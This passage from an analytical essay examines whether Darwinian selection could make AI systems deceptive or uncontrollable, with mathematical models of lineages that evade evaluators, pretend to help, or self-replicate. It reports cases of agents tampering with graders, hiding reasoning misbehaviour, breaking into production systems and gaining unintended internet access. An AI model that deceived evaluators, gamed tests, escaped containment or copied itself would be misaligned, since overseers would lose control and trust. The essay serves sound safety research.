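The first is aviation. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. Better engineering and national and international rules also made flying safer. The second is nuclear power, where safety standards rose over the decades, although early critics predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would let them slip. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste. Its record on the spread of weapons is more mixed. Some states used foreign help with civilian reactors to support weapons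 programmes, but governments have also offered such help to persuade others not to build weapons.

These cases show that competition does not always erode safety, and they also show what prevented it from doing so. A plane crash is public, investigators can usually trace its causes, and the airline's own customers are among the victims. Reactor regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood kinds of failure, such as a loss of coolant that melts the core. But if an AI agent misleads someone on its user's behalf, the user may never find out or may even benefit. This situation is closer to El and Zou's social-media experiments, in which training for approval often increased disinformation, than to an airline's.

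Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI's wide range of uses makes it harder to regulate, but they argue that many uses will lead to many tests and rules, so people will select AI systems by many different standards. That should help against faults that the tests can detect, but much less against a fault that all the tests miss for the same reason.

Boudry's 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* adds that commercial pressure might even favour safety, citing Will Rinehart's argument that AI companies are racing towards better alignment, since newer models score better on alignment tests. This is some evidence that domestication is working, though reward-seeking could account for some of the improvement.

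### Opaque models

Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers, who often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, to breeders, who knew nothing about DNA for most of history and still didn't make crops selfish. Some of the breeders' potatoes turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again, and plant breeders still sometimes bombard genes with radiation and look for useful mutants. The comparison answers a possible objection, that developers who don't understand their models select blindly even when they choose deliberately.

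Opacity limits what people know about the systems they choose, but it doesn't give the systems control over their own reproduction. Darwin similarly wrote that people can select only for what they can see, whereas nature acts on every internal organ. A breeder who selects for appearance leaves other traits to chance or to other kinds of selection.

Müller and colleagues describe the testing of complex AI systems as "phenotypic", meaning that testers examine behaviour rather than its internal causes. Such tests can easily miss rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 test tasks will reveal nothing, yet customers could expect about 100 such failures in 100 million tasks. Boudry grants that this limitation is probably real and carries some risk, but repeats that all domestication was like this until recently. That precedent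 is less reassuring when an AI failure could do much more harm than a poisonous potato.

### Traits that selectors can't see

A more serious difficulty arises if an AI system understands how people select it. This understanding is part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and how people train and use it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with this knowledge would try to undermine its domestication by hiding its selfishness. They reply with the circularity objection, that only an already selfish system would have this motive.

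This objection leaves two gaps. First, the unwanted trait could come from training, as reward-seeking does. A reward-seeking model might behave well only when it predicts that its output will be graded. Boudry and Friederich set aside such cases as non-Darwinian, but admit that this distinction would be little consolation if the result were a catastrophe.

Second, a trait can be hidden without any motive to hide it. Boudry's example is a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators, although the moth does not know it is deceiving them. Similarly, some AI systems might happen to behave better in tests than in use, and selection by testers would favour them for that reason.

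Boudry and Friederich also say that a Darwinian story requires many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the trait. Suppose, for example, that selfish variants would spread 20% faster than honest ones if nobody tested them, and that tests never reject an honest variant. If the tests catch a proportion d of selfish variants, the relative fitness of those variants is 1.2 × (1 − d), so selfishness declines if the tests catch more than one in six of them.

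If tests catch 90% of openly selfish variants, those variants disappear quickly. But if tests catch only 10% of selfish variants that behave well when tested, their relative fitness is 1.08, so they spread. They would need about 90 generations to grow from one in 1,000 to half the population. By Lo and Zhao's estimate of 25 to 120 training cycles per human generation, that would take decades for whole models, which gives developers time to improve their tests. Prompts and agents' stored notes can turn over much faster. Boudry and Friederich's argument is therefore good for successive model releases but weaker for the software around a model.

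### Evolvable AI

The most detailed reply to their optimism came in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller studies the evolution of viruses. Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist who, with John Maynard Smith, wrote the 1995 book that made major evolutionary transitions a famous topic. Müller and colleagues think that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution could emerge soon.

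They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, much as in domestication. In the ecosystem scenario, which corresponds to blind selection among feral systems, systems succeed by spreading in an open environment, and human control weakens.

Developers already use the breeder scenario. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the *PNAS* article, lists several examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve the instructions that people give language models by repeatedly varying them and keeping the better ones. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that contained central, already known ideas in machine learning. In all these cases, people wrote the tests that determined which versions were kept.

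### Parasites made of code

The evidence about the ecosystem scenario comes mostly from digital evolution, in which researchers let small computer programs copy themselves. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, programs competed for memory and processing time. Copying errors made the programs vary, and Ray set no goal for them to reach. As *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes, shorter programs that copied themselves faster became common first. Parasites appeared next, which needed other programs to reproduce. Some hosts became immune, and hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites appeared. Programs later evolved to cooperate, and cheats invaded the cooperators.

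A later platform, Avida, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded programs for performing logical tasks. Conflict evolved there too, and competition between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex functions. Avida doesn't fit either scenario exactly, because its designers chose the rewards but did not plan the parasites' effects.

Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, 2026), self-replication instead arose among random programs. The tasks in their environment affected how the programs began copying themselves, and copying in turn changed how they evolved to solve the tasks. Useful work and self-copying can therefore evolve together, at least in tiny programs.

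These experiments strongly support the claim that parasites and cheats evolve readily when programs copy themselves and nobody chooses among them. The parasites in Tierra evolved without intelligence or any wish to exploit others. But researchers designed these worlds to let programs reproduce on their own, so the experiments can't show whether AI agents will ever live under such conditions.

### Why AI might be harder to control than livestock

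Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected for traits that did not help animals escape. Giving more milk, for example, does not make a cow harder to fence in. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help them deceive people and avoid control.

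AI systems may not need high intelligence to cause harm. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread, even though it has no brain. Harm does not require hostility either. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms by releasing oxygen. The institute argues that people and AI systems share resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently would eventually take some that people need. For these reasons, Müller and colleagues consider evolvability a more important milestone than human-level intelligence.

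AI systems could also evolve faster than organisms because they do not have to wait for lucky mutations. They can inherit learned improvements, combine parts of several models and draw on large libraries of public code. Müller and colleagues compare borrowed code to gene transfer among bacteria and to cancer's reuse of the body's developmental programmes. An AI agent that needed a new ability might find working code instead of evolving it from scratch.

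The parallel with bacteria is a good reason to expect rapid change, since borrowing speeds up the search for useful variants. But borrowing also weakens selection among lineages, because it matters less which lineage found a variant first.

### When control selects for escape

Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect attempt to control a feral AI would favour the variants best able to evade control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 copies of a self-replicating program are loose on the internet, and ten of them are hard to detect. In each round, defenders remove 90% of the ordinary copies but only 50% of the hard-to-detect ones, and each surviving copy then becomes four.

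| Round | Ordinary copies | Hard-to-detect copies | Total | Hard-to-detect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 396 | 20 | 416 | 5% |
| 3 | 63 | 80 | 143 | 56% |
| 5 | 10 | 320 | 330 | 97% |
| 7 | 2 | 1,280 | 1,282 | Over 99% |

The defenders seem to be winning for three rounds, but by the seventh there are more copies than at the start, and nearly all are hard to detect.

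Avoiding this outcome doesn't require perfect control, contrary to the institute's statement. In the example, removing 80% of the hard-to-detect copies in each round would reduce their number too, because of every five, one would survive and become four. Their share of the total would still grow as their number fell toward zero. Smallpox was eradicated without perfect control. Defenders need to keep reducing the number of copies of every variant until none is left, before a better-hidden variant appears. This is much easier when there are only a few copies.

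The proposals in *Evolvable AI* therefore aim mainly at prevention. The first is to require human approval before an AI system can deploy or host a copy of itself. The second is to treat changes to models as genetic material, recording where each modification or merger came from and reviewing it before others inherit it. The third is to change what succeeds, for instance by routinely testing for deception so that deceptive systems lose out. Müller and colleagues also call for licences, gradual releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

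### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry responded to these arguments in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and condensed the essay into a *PNAS* commentary, which appeared in July 2026 with a reply from Müller and colleagues. Both sides agree that blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how reassuring domestication should be.

Boudry rejects the claim that selecting for intelligence weakens control. Chess programs now far surpass the best human players, yet they are no harder to control. He argues that a drive for self-preservation would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an AI agent can write code and use other computers. Reward-seeking suggests that training is a third possible source of unwanted drives,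 although seeking reward is not the same as a drive for self-preservation.

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, when anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Boudry answers that the breeding of animals and crops was never centrally controlled either. Thousands of breeders with different tastes produced medieval crops and dogs, and he argues that similar variety among the people selecting AI systems makes it less likely that all of them will become selfish. That seems right about the average system. But the more people can copy a model, the greater the chance that someone will breed a dangerous one, and no one can then withdraw it from everybody else.

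Even if a company selects AI systems for docility, an online platform may later select them for holding users' attention, and criminals may select them for the ability to attack computers. Boudry replies that people are still doing the breeding, just as tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes. This is true of criminals who know what they want, but less true of users who keep returning to a chatbot without wanting it to be addictive. Their choices resemble Darwin's unconscious selection, in which people do the selecting but don't intend the result. Selection by people can therefore produce traits that nobody intended, which is one of the main dangers of blind selection.

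Müller and colleagues had argued that models already deceive people and can contain hidden triggers that survive safety training. Boudry attributes apparent deception largely to models' ability to continue a story. Given a scenario about a rogue AI, a model writes what a rogue AI would write, just as it would write declarations of love in a romance. Developers also retrain models when they find such behaviour, so deception seems to reduce a model's chances of spreading.

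In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. The systems could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to make copies that vary and inherit traits. Boudry answers that a language model has no stake in the outcome, so it only appears to deceive. This is a reasonable point about the meaning of "deception", but it doesn't remove the risk. If a chatbot tricks an employee into revealing a password, the password is no longer secret, even if the chatbot has no stake in the outcome.

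The April article called some techniques, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which of its agents reproduce, and that none of these agents reproduces in the wild. The objection is correct, and Müller and colleagues did not contest it in their reply. They instead cited AI systems that had already copied themselves, in some cases without explicit prompting, but copying is only one step towards a lineage that can survive by itself. According to The Brighter Side of News, their own April article had described known agents as incapable of *full* self-replication and noted that people still maintain the systems.

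Müller and colleagues compared AI to Covid, asking whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of natural selection in other species, while people have controlled AI throughout its existence. The reply says that Boudry misread the comparison, which was meant to be about prevention. It argues that people knew every conceivable route by which new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and that stricter rules could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew them all, and adds that closing wet markets would have lowered the risk without eliminating it. The comparison is poor as a claim about evolution but more sensible as a claim about acting early, though "every conceivable route" is hard to defend.

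Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and opposition to genetically modified Golden Rice left children without a source of vitamin A. Boudry is more sympathetic to legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower rule, which applies only to catastrophic and irreversible risks.

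This dispute matters for licences and audits, which could delay useful products, but it matters little for restricting replication, because few useful products need to spread without permission. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but expects some to escape eventually, by accident or through malice.

Boudry does not expect this to destroy humanity. Attackers and defenders have fought over computer viruses for decades without either side winning permanently, and well-behaved AI systems could help hunt feral ones. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely wipe out their prey. But parasites and predators need the species they exploit, and an AI system that no longer needed people would be more like a competitor. Boudry mentions a case of this kind in a footnote, where he notes that humans drove several large animals to extinction. He replies that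 feral AI systems would face capable domesticated ones, while the humans who hunted mammoths faced large, dumb animals. The outcome would then depend on whether the domesticated systems stayed both loyal and strong enough to win.

### Human control in late 2026

People still control most AI reproduction. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that people decide which systems receive computing resources, and therefore which lineages grow. Large models need costly hardware, so a copy that nobody pays for has to take its resources from someone. Control is much looser for models with public weights, because the developer can't stop people who have downloaded one from copying or changing it. These models therefore lack the complete, central control of reproduction that Müller and colleagues recommend, though people still do the copying.

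Developers have also had trouble controlling what their most capable models do. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model designed to work alone for long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI noticed the behaviour by monitoring a limited internal release. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This is roughly domestication as Boudry describes it, although OpenAI improved its tests only after the behaviour had occurred.

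After a security incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. In November 2026, the company reported that it had paused work on its most capable models again that autumn after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses show that a developer can interrupt its models' development despite competition, but also that containment sometimes fails.

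A model that escapes its test environment is not yet feral, since it may never copy itself. Even if it does, identical copies would only form a clone. Rana and Singh propose checking for five properties that together would allow a lineage to evolve. The table applies their list to AI agents in late 2026.

| Property | Present in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Creating new copies without human help | In some studies |
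| Keeping prompts, memories, tools or code that later copies inherit | Yes, in many agents |
| Changing through rewriting, further training or merging | Yes, often under human direction |
| Facing pressures that favour some variants | Yes, mostly from tests, users and markets |
| Access to browsers, cloud computers or other outside systems | Yes, in many agents |

Rana and Singh would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to record each system's ancestry. These records would matter most for the first property in the table. The other four are already common because they make agents useful, so control over copying is the main thing keeping domesticated AI from becoming a feral population.

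## Mathematical models of selection among AI lineages

In a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model. He complained that Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80% based on verbal arguments, although biologists and economists have plenty of evolutionary models to borrow. Cowen said a model should include people's preference for AI systems that please them, and their ability to write contracts that reward AI systems for good results, as employers do with staff. Risk-averse systems would shirk somewhat under such contracts. If they shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would then work against shirking.

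By 2026 several researchers had modelled selection among AI systems. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, modelled AI systems that design their own successors. Lo and Zhao had earlier compared adaptation speeds by considering one population at a time, but they now modelled human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. Both models let people influence which systems spread, as Cowen wanted. In both, selection can favour useful systems, but what else it favours depends heavily on how well people can distinguish systems that are helpful from those that only appear to be.

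### Systems that design their successors

The model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* repeats two steps. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. Each program then designs its successors. If program m has fitness fₘ and designs program n with probability Qₙₘ, the amount of n in the next generation is

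yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where the sum runs over all the parents m. People control f but not Q, because what a program designs depends on its code.

Harris assumes that no AI program ever recreates an ancestor's design, so the possible designs form a branching tree and every generation consists entirely of new programs. DNA mutations, by contrast, can reverse, so a biological population can settle into a stable mixture of types.

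The biologist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that, without mutation, selection raises a population's average fitness by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises to 2.5. This increase is the selection term of the Price equation when the trait is fitness itself. The transmission term is zero when offspring are copies of their parents. When an AI system designs something very different from itself, the transmission term can be large and can be negative, so average fitness may fall despite selection.

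The simplest example is a tree with a single path, in which each program designs exactly one successor. Only one design exists at a time, so there are no alternatives to select from. Fitness follows the sequence of designs and could fall towards zero, as in 1, ½, ¼ and so on. An AI system might design something worse than itself because a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards a much better design.

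### The lineage exponent

A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Harris measures long-run success with the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations. The lineage exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A lineage's exponent is the average factor by which it multiplies per generation in the long run, if that average settles to a fixed value. Suppose program A has fitness 3 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. A's lineage is three times as large as B's after one generation. But A's exponent is 1.5 and B's is 2, so B's lineage is larger after five generations and about 79 times as large as A's after 20.

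A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects its most successful branch. When every program has an exponent, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's will shrink to a negligible share of the population, however common it becomes in the meantime. This is a practical problem because people allocate resources according to what a program does now, but which lineage takes over depends on what the program's descendants will design later.

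### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris found that fitness does rise if every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that any design can reach.

To see why, suppose we modify the single path so that the first program has fitness 1, its successor has fitness 2, and every later design has fitness 0.5. The table compares average fitness without locking and with a 10% chance of a locked copy at each step.

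| Generation | Without locking | With 10% locked copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

The locked copies of the second program make up only about 9% of the population in generation 2. Their number doubles each generation while most other groups shrink, so they soon take over.

If we assume only that each program has at least probability η of designing something no worse than itself, the population's long-run growth has a floor, but average fitness can keep rising and falling. This can also happen with locking if fitness has no upper limit, because a much fitter new design could outgrow all the earlier locked copies while many of its own offspring were failures, and this could happen repeatedly.

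Developers can come close to locking by storing old models and continuing to run them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, in which any earlier agent can still become a parent, serves a similar purpose. But locking requires a copy's fitness to stay constant forever, and an old model may become less useful when its tasks change or attackers learn its weaknesses.

High fitness may not be good for people either. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the number of bad programs matters even if their share of the population approaches zero. If that share halves every generation while the total population triples, the number of bad programs grows by half each generation.

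### Selection for capability and deception

The most important result for Hendrycks's argument concerns deception. Harris treats each program as a combination of a capability and a strategy for deceiving evaluators. The two add up to the program's fitness:

f = f_C + f_D

If usefulness and deceptiveness also evolve independently, and the locking condition and the upper limit on fitness both hold, each converges to its highest reachable value. Selection for useful systems then also produces systems that are as deceptive as possible.

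For example, suppose capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 3. A fully capable and honest program has fitness 10, while an equally capable and fully deceptive one has fitness 13. If they start out equally common and their offspring inherit these traits unchanged, the deceptive program is almost 14 times as common as the honest one after ten generations. The people running this selection still get very capable systems, so they may see little sign that anything is wrong.

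The result depends on deception taking no effort away from improving capability. If designing a good deception used up effort that would have added more than 3 to capability, the honest program would win. The result also depends on people never changing the fitness function, even after they discover that a program has deceived them.

Harris provisionally recommends allocating resources by objective, automated tests rather than human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, but systems could still cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests, which is a serious limitation. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's production systems.

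How good would the tests have to be? Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives each simulated model a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a test score and a real value to the world, and only the scores affect which models reproduce. A belief is deceptive if it has a good score but does harm. If scores and values follow a standard bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ, the proportion of deceptive beliefs before selection is

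1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Before selection, 25% of beliefs are deceptive when scores have nothing to do with value, and about 10% are still deceptive when the correlation is 0.8. After selection in the simplest simulations, an average of 35% of beliefs were deceptive at a correlation of 0 and none were at a correlation of 1. The strength of selection mainly affected how quickly the population reached its final proportion of deceptive beliefs, and had little effect on the proportion itself.

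In a more complicated version, Eicher found that deception fell significantly without a loss in test performance only when the model combined mutation, improving evaluators and changing tests. This suggests that Harris's model, because its fitness function is fixed, may overstate how hard deception is to control if evaluators keep improving.

### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao ask whether selection can still favour helping people when doing so takes resources that an AI lineage could have used to copy itself. Making people better off isn't enough, because if a healthier or richer population buys more hardware for every AI system, rival lineages benefit as much as the one that helped.

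For selection to favor helpfulness, it must benefit the helpful lineage in particular. In the model, this benefit comes when all the instances in a lineage fail together, which can happen because of a flaw in their common weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Helpfulness puts the lineage at a disadvantage in normal times, but gives it an advantage after such a failure if people restore helpful instances first.

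Each instance either helps people or works only towards its own replication, which Lo and Zhao call being self-directed. The lineage passes on f, the proportion of its instances that help. The other quantities are:

- p, the probability of a shared failure in one cycle of training and deployment
- c, the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping
- s, people's targeting accuracy, which is the probability that they restore a helpful instance (they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s)
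- h_H and h_A, the number of successors an instance has after a failure because of human restoration and because of the lineage's own ability to restore itself
- m, the number of successors a self-directed instance has in a normal cycle

The lineage's long-run growth rate is then

I(f) = p ln[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)]

The first term rises with f if s is above ½, and the second falls. Suppose failures occur in 5% of cycles, helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, people target perfectly, and the lineage can't restore itself. Self-directed instances have two successors in a normal cycle, and each instance that people restore has one after a failure. The table shows how much a lineage grows in 20 cycles.

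| Instances that help | Growth with no failure | Growth with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,049,000-fold | Extinct |
| Half | 376,000-fold | 99,000-fold |
| All | 127,000-fold | 71,000-fold |

A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure destroys it. One that always helps survives, but it grows more slowly than it could because it helps more than it needs to for protection against failure. With these numbers, the best proportion is one half. Lineages with the right mixture outgrow the others even if no instance cares about people or foresees the failure.

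The mixture works only if instances of the same lineage can act differently at the same time. Copies of one model may not be able to, because they share weights and may respond to a situation in the same way. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, where all the instances in a lineage act together. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none, and helpfulness disappears at a lower level of autonomy.

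### Thresholds for targeting and autonomy

In general, the proportion of helpful instances that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is a deduction for restoration that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third is a deduction for the lineage's ability to restore itself. In the example, lowering targeting accuracy from 100% to 90% reduces f* from 50% to 38%. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can, f* falls to 26%. At two-tenths it is 14%, and at four-tenths it is zero.

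People's targeting must therefore be accurate enough, and the lineage's autonomous restoration must be weak enough compared with human restoration. Both thresholds are harder to meet when shared failures are rare. The cost of helping is 10% throughout the table.

| Chance of failure per cycle | Highest possible f* | Targeting accuracy needed, with no autonomous restoration | Autonomous restoration (relative to human) that ends helping, with perfect targeting |
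|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 53% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

This implies that making AI infrastructure more reliable would weaken the incentive to help people, because a lineage that rarely fails has little need for insurance.

People can avoid relying on failures by also rewarding helpful instances in normal times, with extra hardware or data for example. If the reward is a fraction B of what an instance normally earns, selection favours complete helpfulness when

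(2s − 1)B ≥ c

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of relatedness. At 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. This condition is the closest either model comes to Cowen's contracts, and it makes Hendrycks's doubts about reciprocity more precise. Reciprocity can work as long as people can recognize helpful systems and have something to give them.

### How the incentive can disappear

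AI lineages may come to depend less on people. In the example with 90% accuracy, an instance that devotes 10% of its resources to helping gains an average of 0.8 successors after a failure. If devoting the same 10% to its own backup systems gained it more than 0.8, selection would favor self-reliance over helping. The change is abrupt because a lineage does best by putting everything into whichever form of insurance yields more successors for the same resources.

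Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a limited number of instances, doubling the AI population halves the human help available to each one. This doubles the ratio of autonomous to human restoration, which in the example could lower f* from 26% to 14% and then to zero.

People may also stop targeting their help, because evaluating AI systems takes effort and people who make no effort still benefit from helpful AI. Lo and Zhao model this with two hereditary types of human, careful and indiscriminate, and find that the careful type dies out if it gets no private benefit from its care. Even with a private benefit, it may survive only if it is common enough to begin with. The free-rider problem is plausible, but human heredity is an odd way to model it. People can change how they evaluate AI within a few years by passing laws or setting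 up institutions, while natural selection among humans takes many generations.

A lineage that helps people may still not help enough to sustain the human population. In the model, helpful activity raises human population growth and self-directed activity lowers it. If a unit of either has an equally large effect, and AI's influence grows without limit, at least half of a lineage's instances must help to offset the harm from the rest, but selection might favour a lineage in which only 38% do. In that case, if AI systems could also grow fast enough without human restoration, the human population would eventually decline to nothing.

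Luck can decide the outcome when the amount of human restoration depends on the size of the human population. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with different sequences of failures. In 52% of them, AI systems became helpful enough to secure lasting human growth within ten human generations. Frequent early failures helped by slowing the growth of the AI population. But in the model, a lineage that can't restore itself at all can't drive people to extinction, because it declines when they do.

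### Penalties and what happens after them

People can also control replication directly. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that reduces the number of successors of any instance that evaluators judge self-directed. Evaluators sometimes penalize helpful instances and miss self-directed ones. Two other strategies avoid the penalty but reduce an instance's payoff. The instance can look helpful without helping, or replicate outside human control.

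In the paper's example, helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, pretending by 15%, and escaping by 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. The table gives each strategy's growth relative to that of an unpenalized self-directed instance.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Pretending | Escaping | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
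| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Helpful |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretending |

Selection favours real help only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, an instance does better by accepting the penalty than by helping. Above it, helpful instances lose so much from mistaken penalties that an instance does better by pretending to help.

Strong penalties can still work. The upper limit exists only because evaluators penalize helpful instances by mistake. If they were wrong 5% of the time instead of 10%, even a 100% penalty would leave helpful instances at 0.855, slightly ahead of the pretenders at 0.850. It is more worrying if pretending is less of a burden than helping. No penalty can then make helping the best strategy, however accurate the evaluators are, because the model assumes that pretence always fools them.

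Something similar happens in training. Lo and Zhao cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop it.

If control over replication ends, selection pushes the population towards whatever proportion the remaining incentives favour. Suppose people stop rewarding or restoring helpful instances more than others, helping reduces reproductive success by 5% per generation, and failures are rare. Fully helpful lineages then shrink to about 8% of their former size relative to self-directed ones over 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao treat as one human generation.

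Erosion can be much slower if people still target their restoration. In three simulated cases, the helpful share of activity averaged at least 87% over the first human generation after control ended, although selection would eventually reduce it to 48%, 38% or 20%. Getting close to those levels typically took 12 to 45 human generations. An AI population could therefore seem safe long after people had given up control, even if the remaining incentives favoured much less help than people needed.

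### Who controls fitness, and what lineages inherit

The two models differ in what people control and in how closely successors resemble their predecessors.

| | Harris | Lo and Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls fitness? | People, by a fixed rule for allocating computing power | People in part, through restoration, rewards and penalties, but lineages can come to restore themselves or escape |
| What do successors inherit? | Whatever their parent designs into them, which may be very little | The lineage's probability of helping, copied exactly |
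| Where do new traits come from? | The parents' designs | Nowhere, since selection acts on a given set of types |
| Can people's behaviour change? | No | Yes, mostly through differences in human reproduction |

In Harris's model, programs can reproduce only with resources that people provide, so the danger is that people reward the wrong thing. This fits AI development in late 2026 fairly well, at least for large models that need expensive hardware. Lo and Zhao add the possibility that people lose control over reproduction, but their model assumes perfect fidelity of inheritance (H in Darwinian space), and successive AI models inherit traits much less faithfully than that. Harris allows fidelity to be so low that a program and its successor have almost nothing in common.

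Neither model represents the companies that compete to build AI, so neither tests Hendrycks's central and most disputed claim, that competition among firms and states would leave developers little choice about which systems to spread. Both models also leave out borrowing between lineages, although developers often adopt one another's methods. Merging code or models would give a system more than one parent, which would not fit Harris's tree. Both models also omit AI systems that work out how people select them and deliberately change their behaviour in response, as a reward-seeking system might.

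Neither Harris nor Lo and Zhao fitted their model to data on deployed systems. Lo and Zhao say that the main quantities are hard to estimate and that they have no record of the kind of shared failure their model needs. They instead drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. In 2.4% of the combinations, selection favoured enough helpfulness for humans to survive. This share rose to 36% with a reward of 20% in normal times, and to 99.7% with more favourable ranges for four of the quantities. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumed values, and the percentages are not estimates of the chance that people will survive.

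OpenAI's temporary suspension of a misbehaving model in July 2026 is a partial example of targeted restoration. But the company strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. People in Lo and Zhao's mathematical model can only favour some existing instances over others, so it leaves out this way for developers to keep AI helpful.

### How close AI systems are to designing their successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine already fits Harris's description on a small scale, because its agents write their successors' code and people wrote the rule for choosing parents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence for the most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data and staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

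METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added unit, or 40% of current progress.

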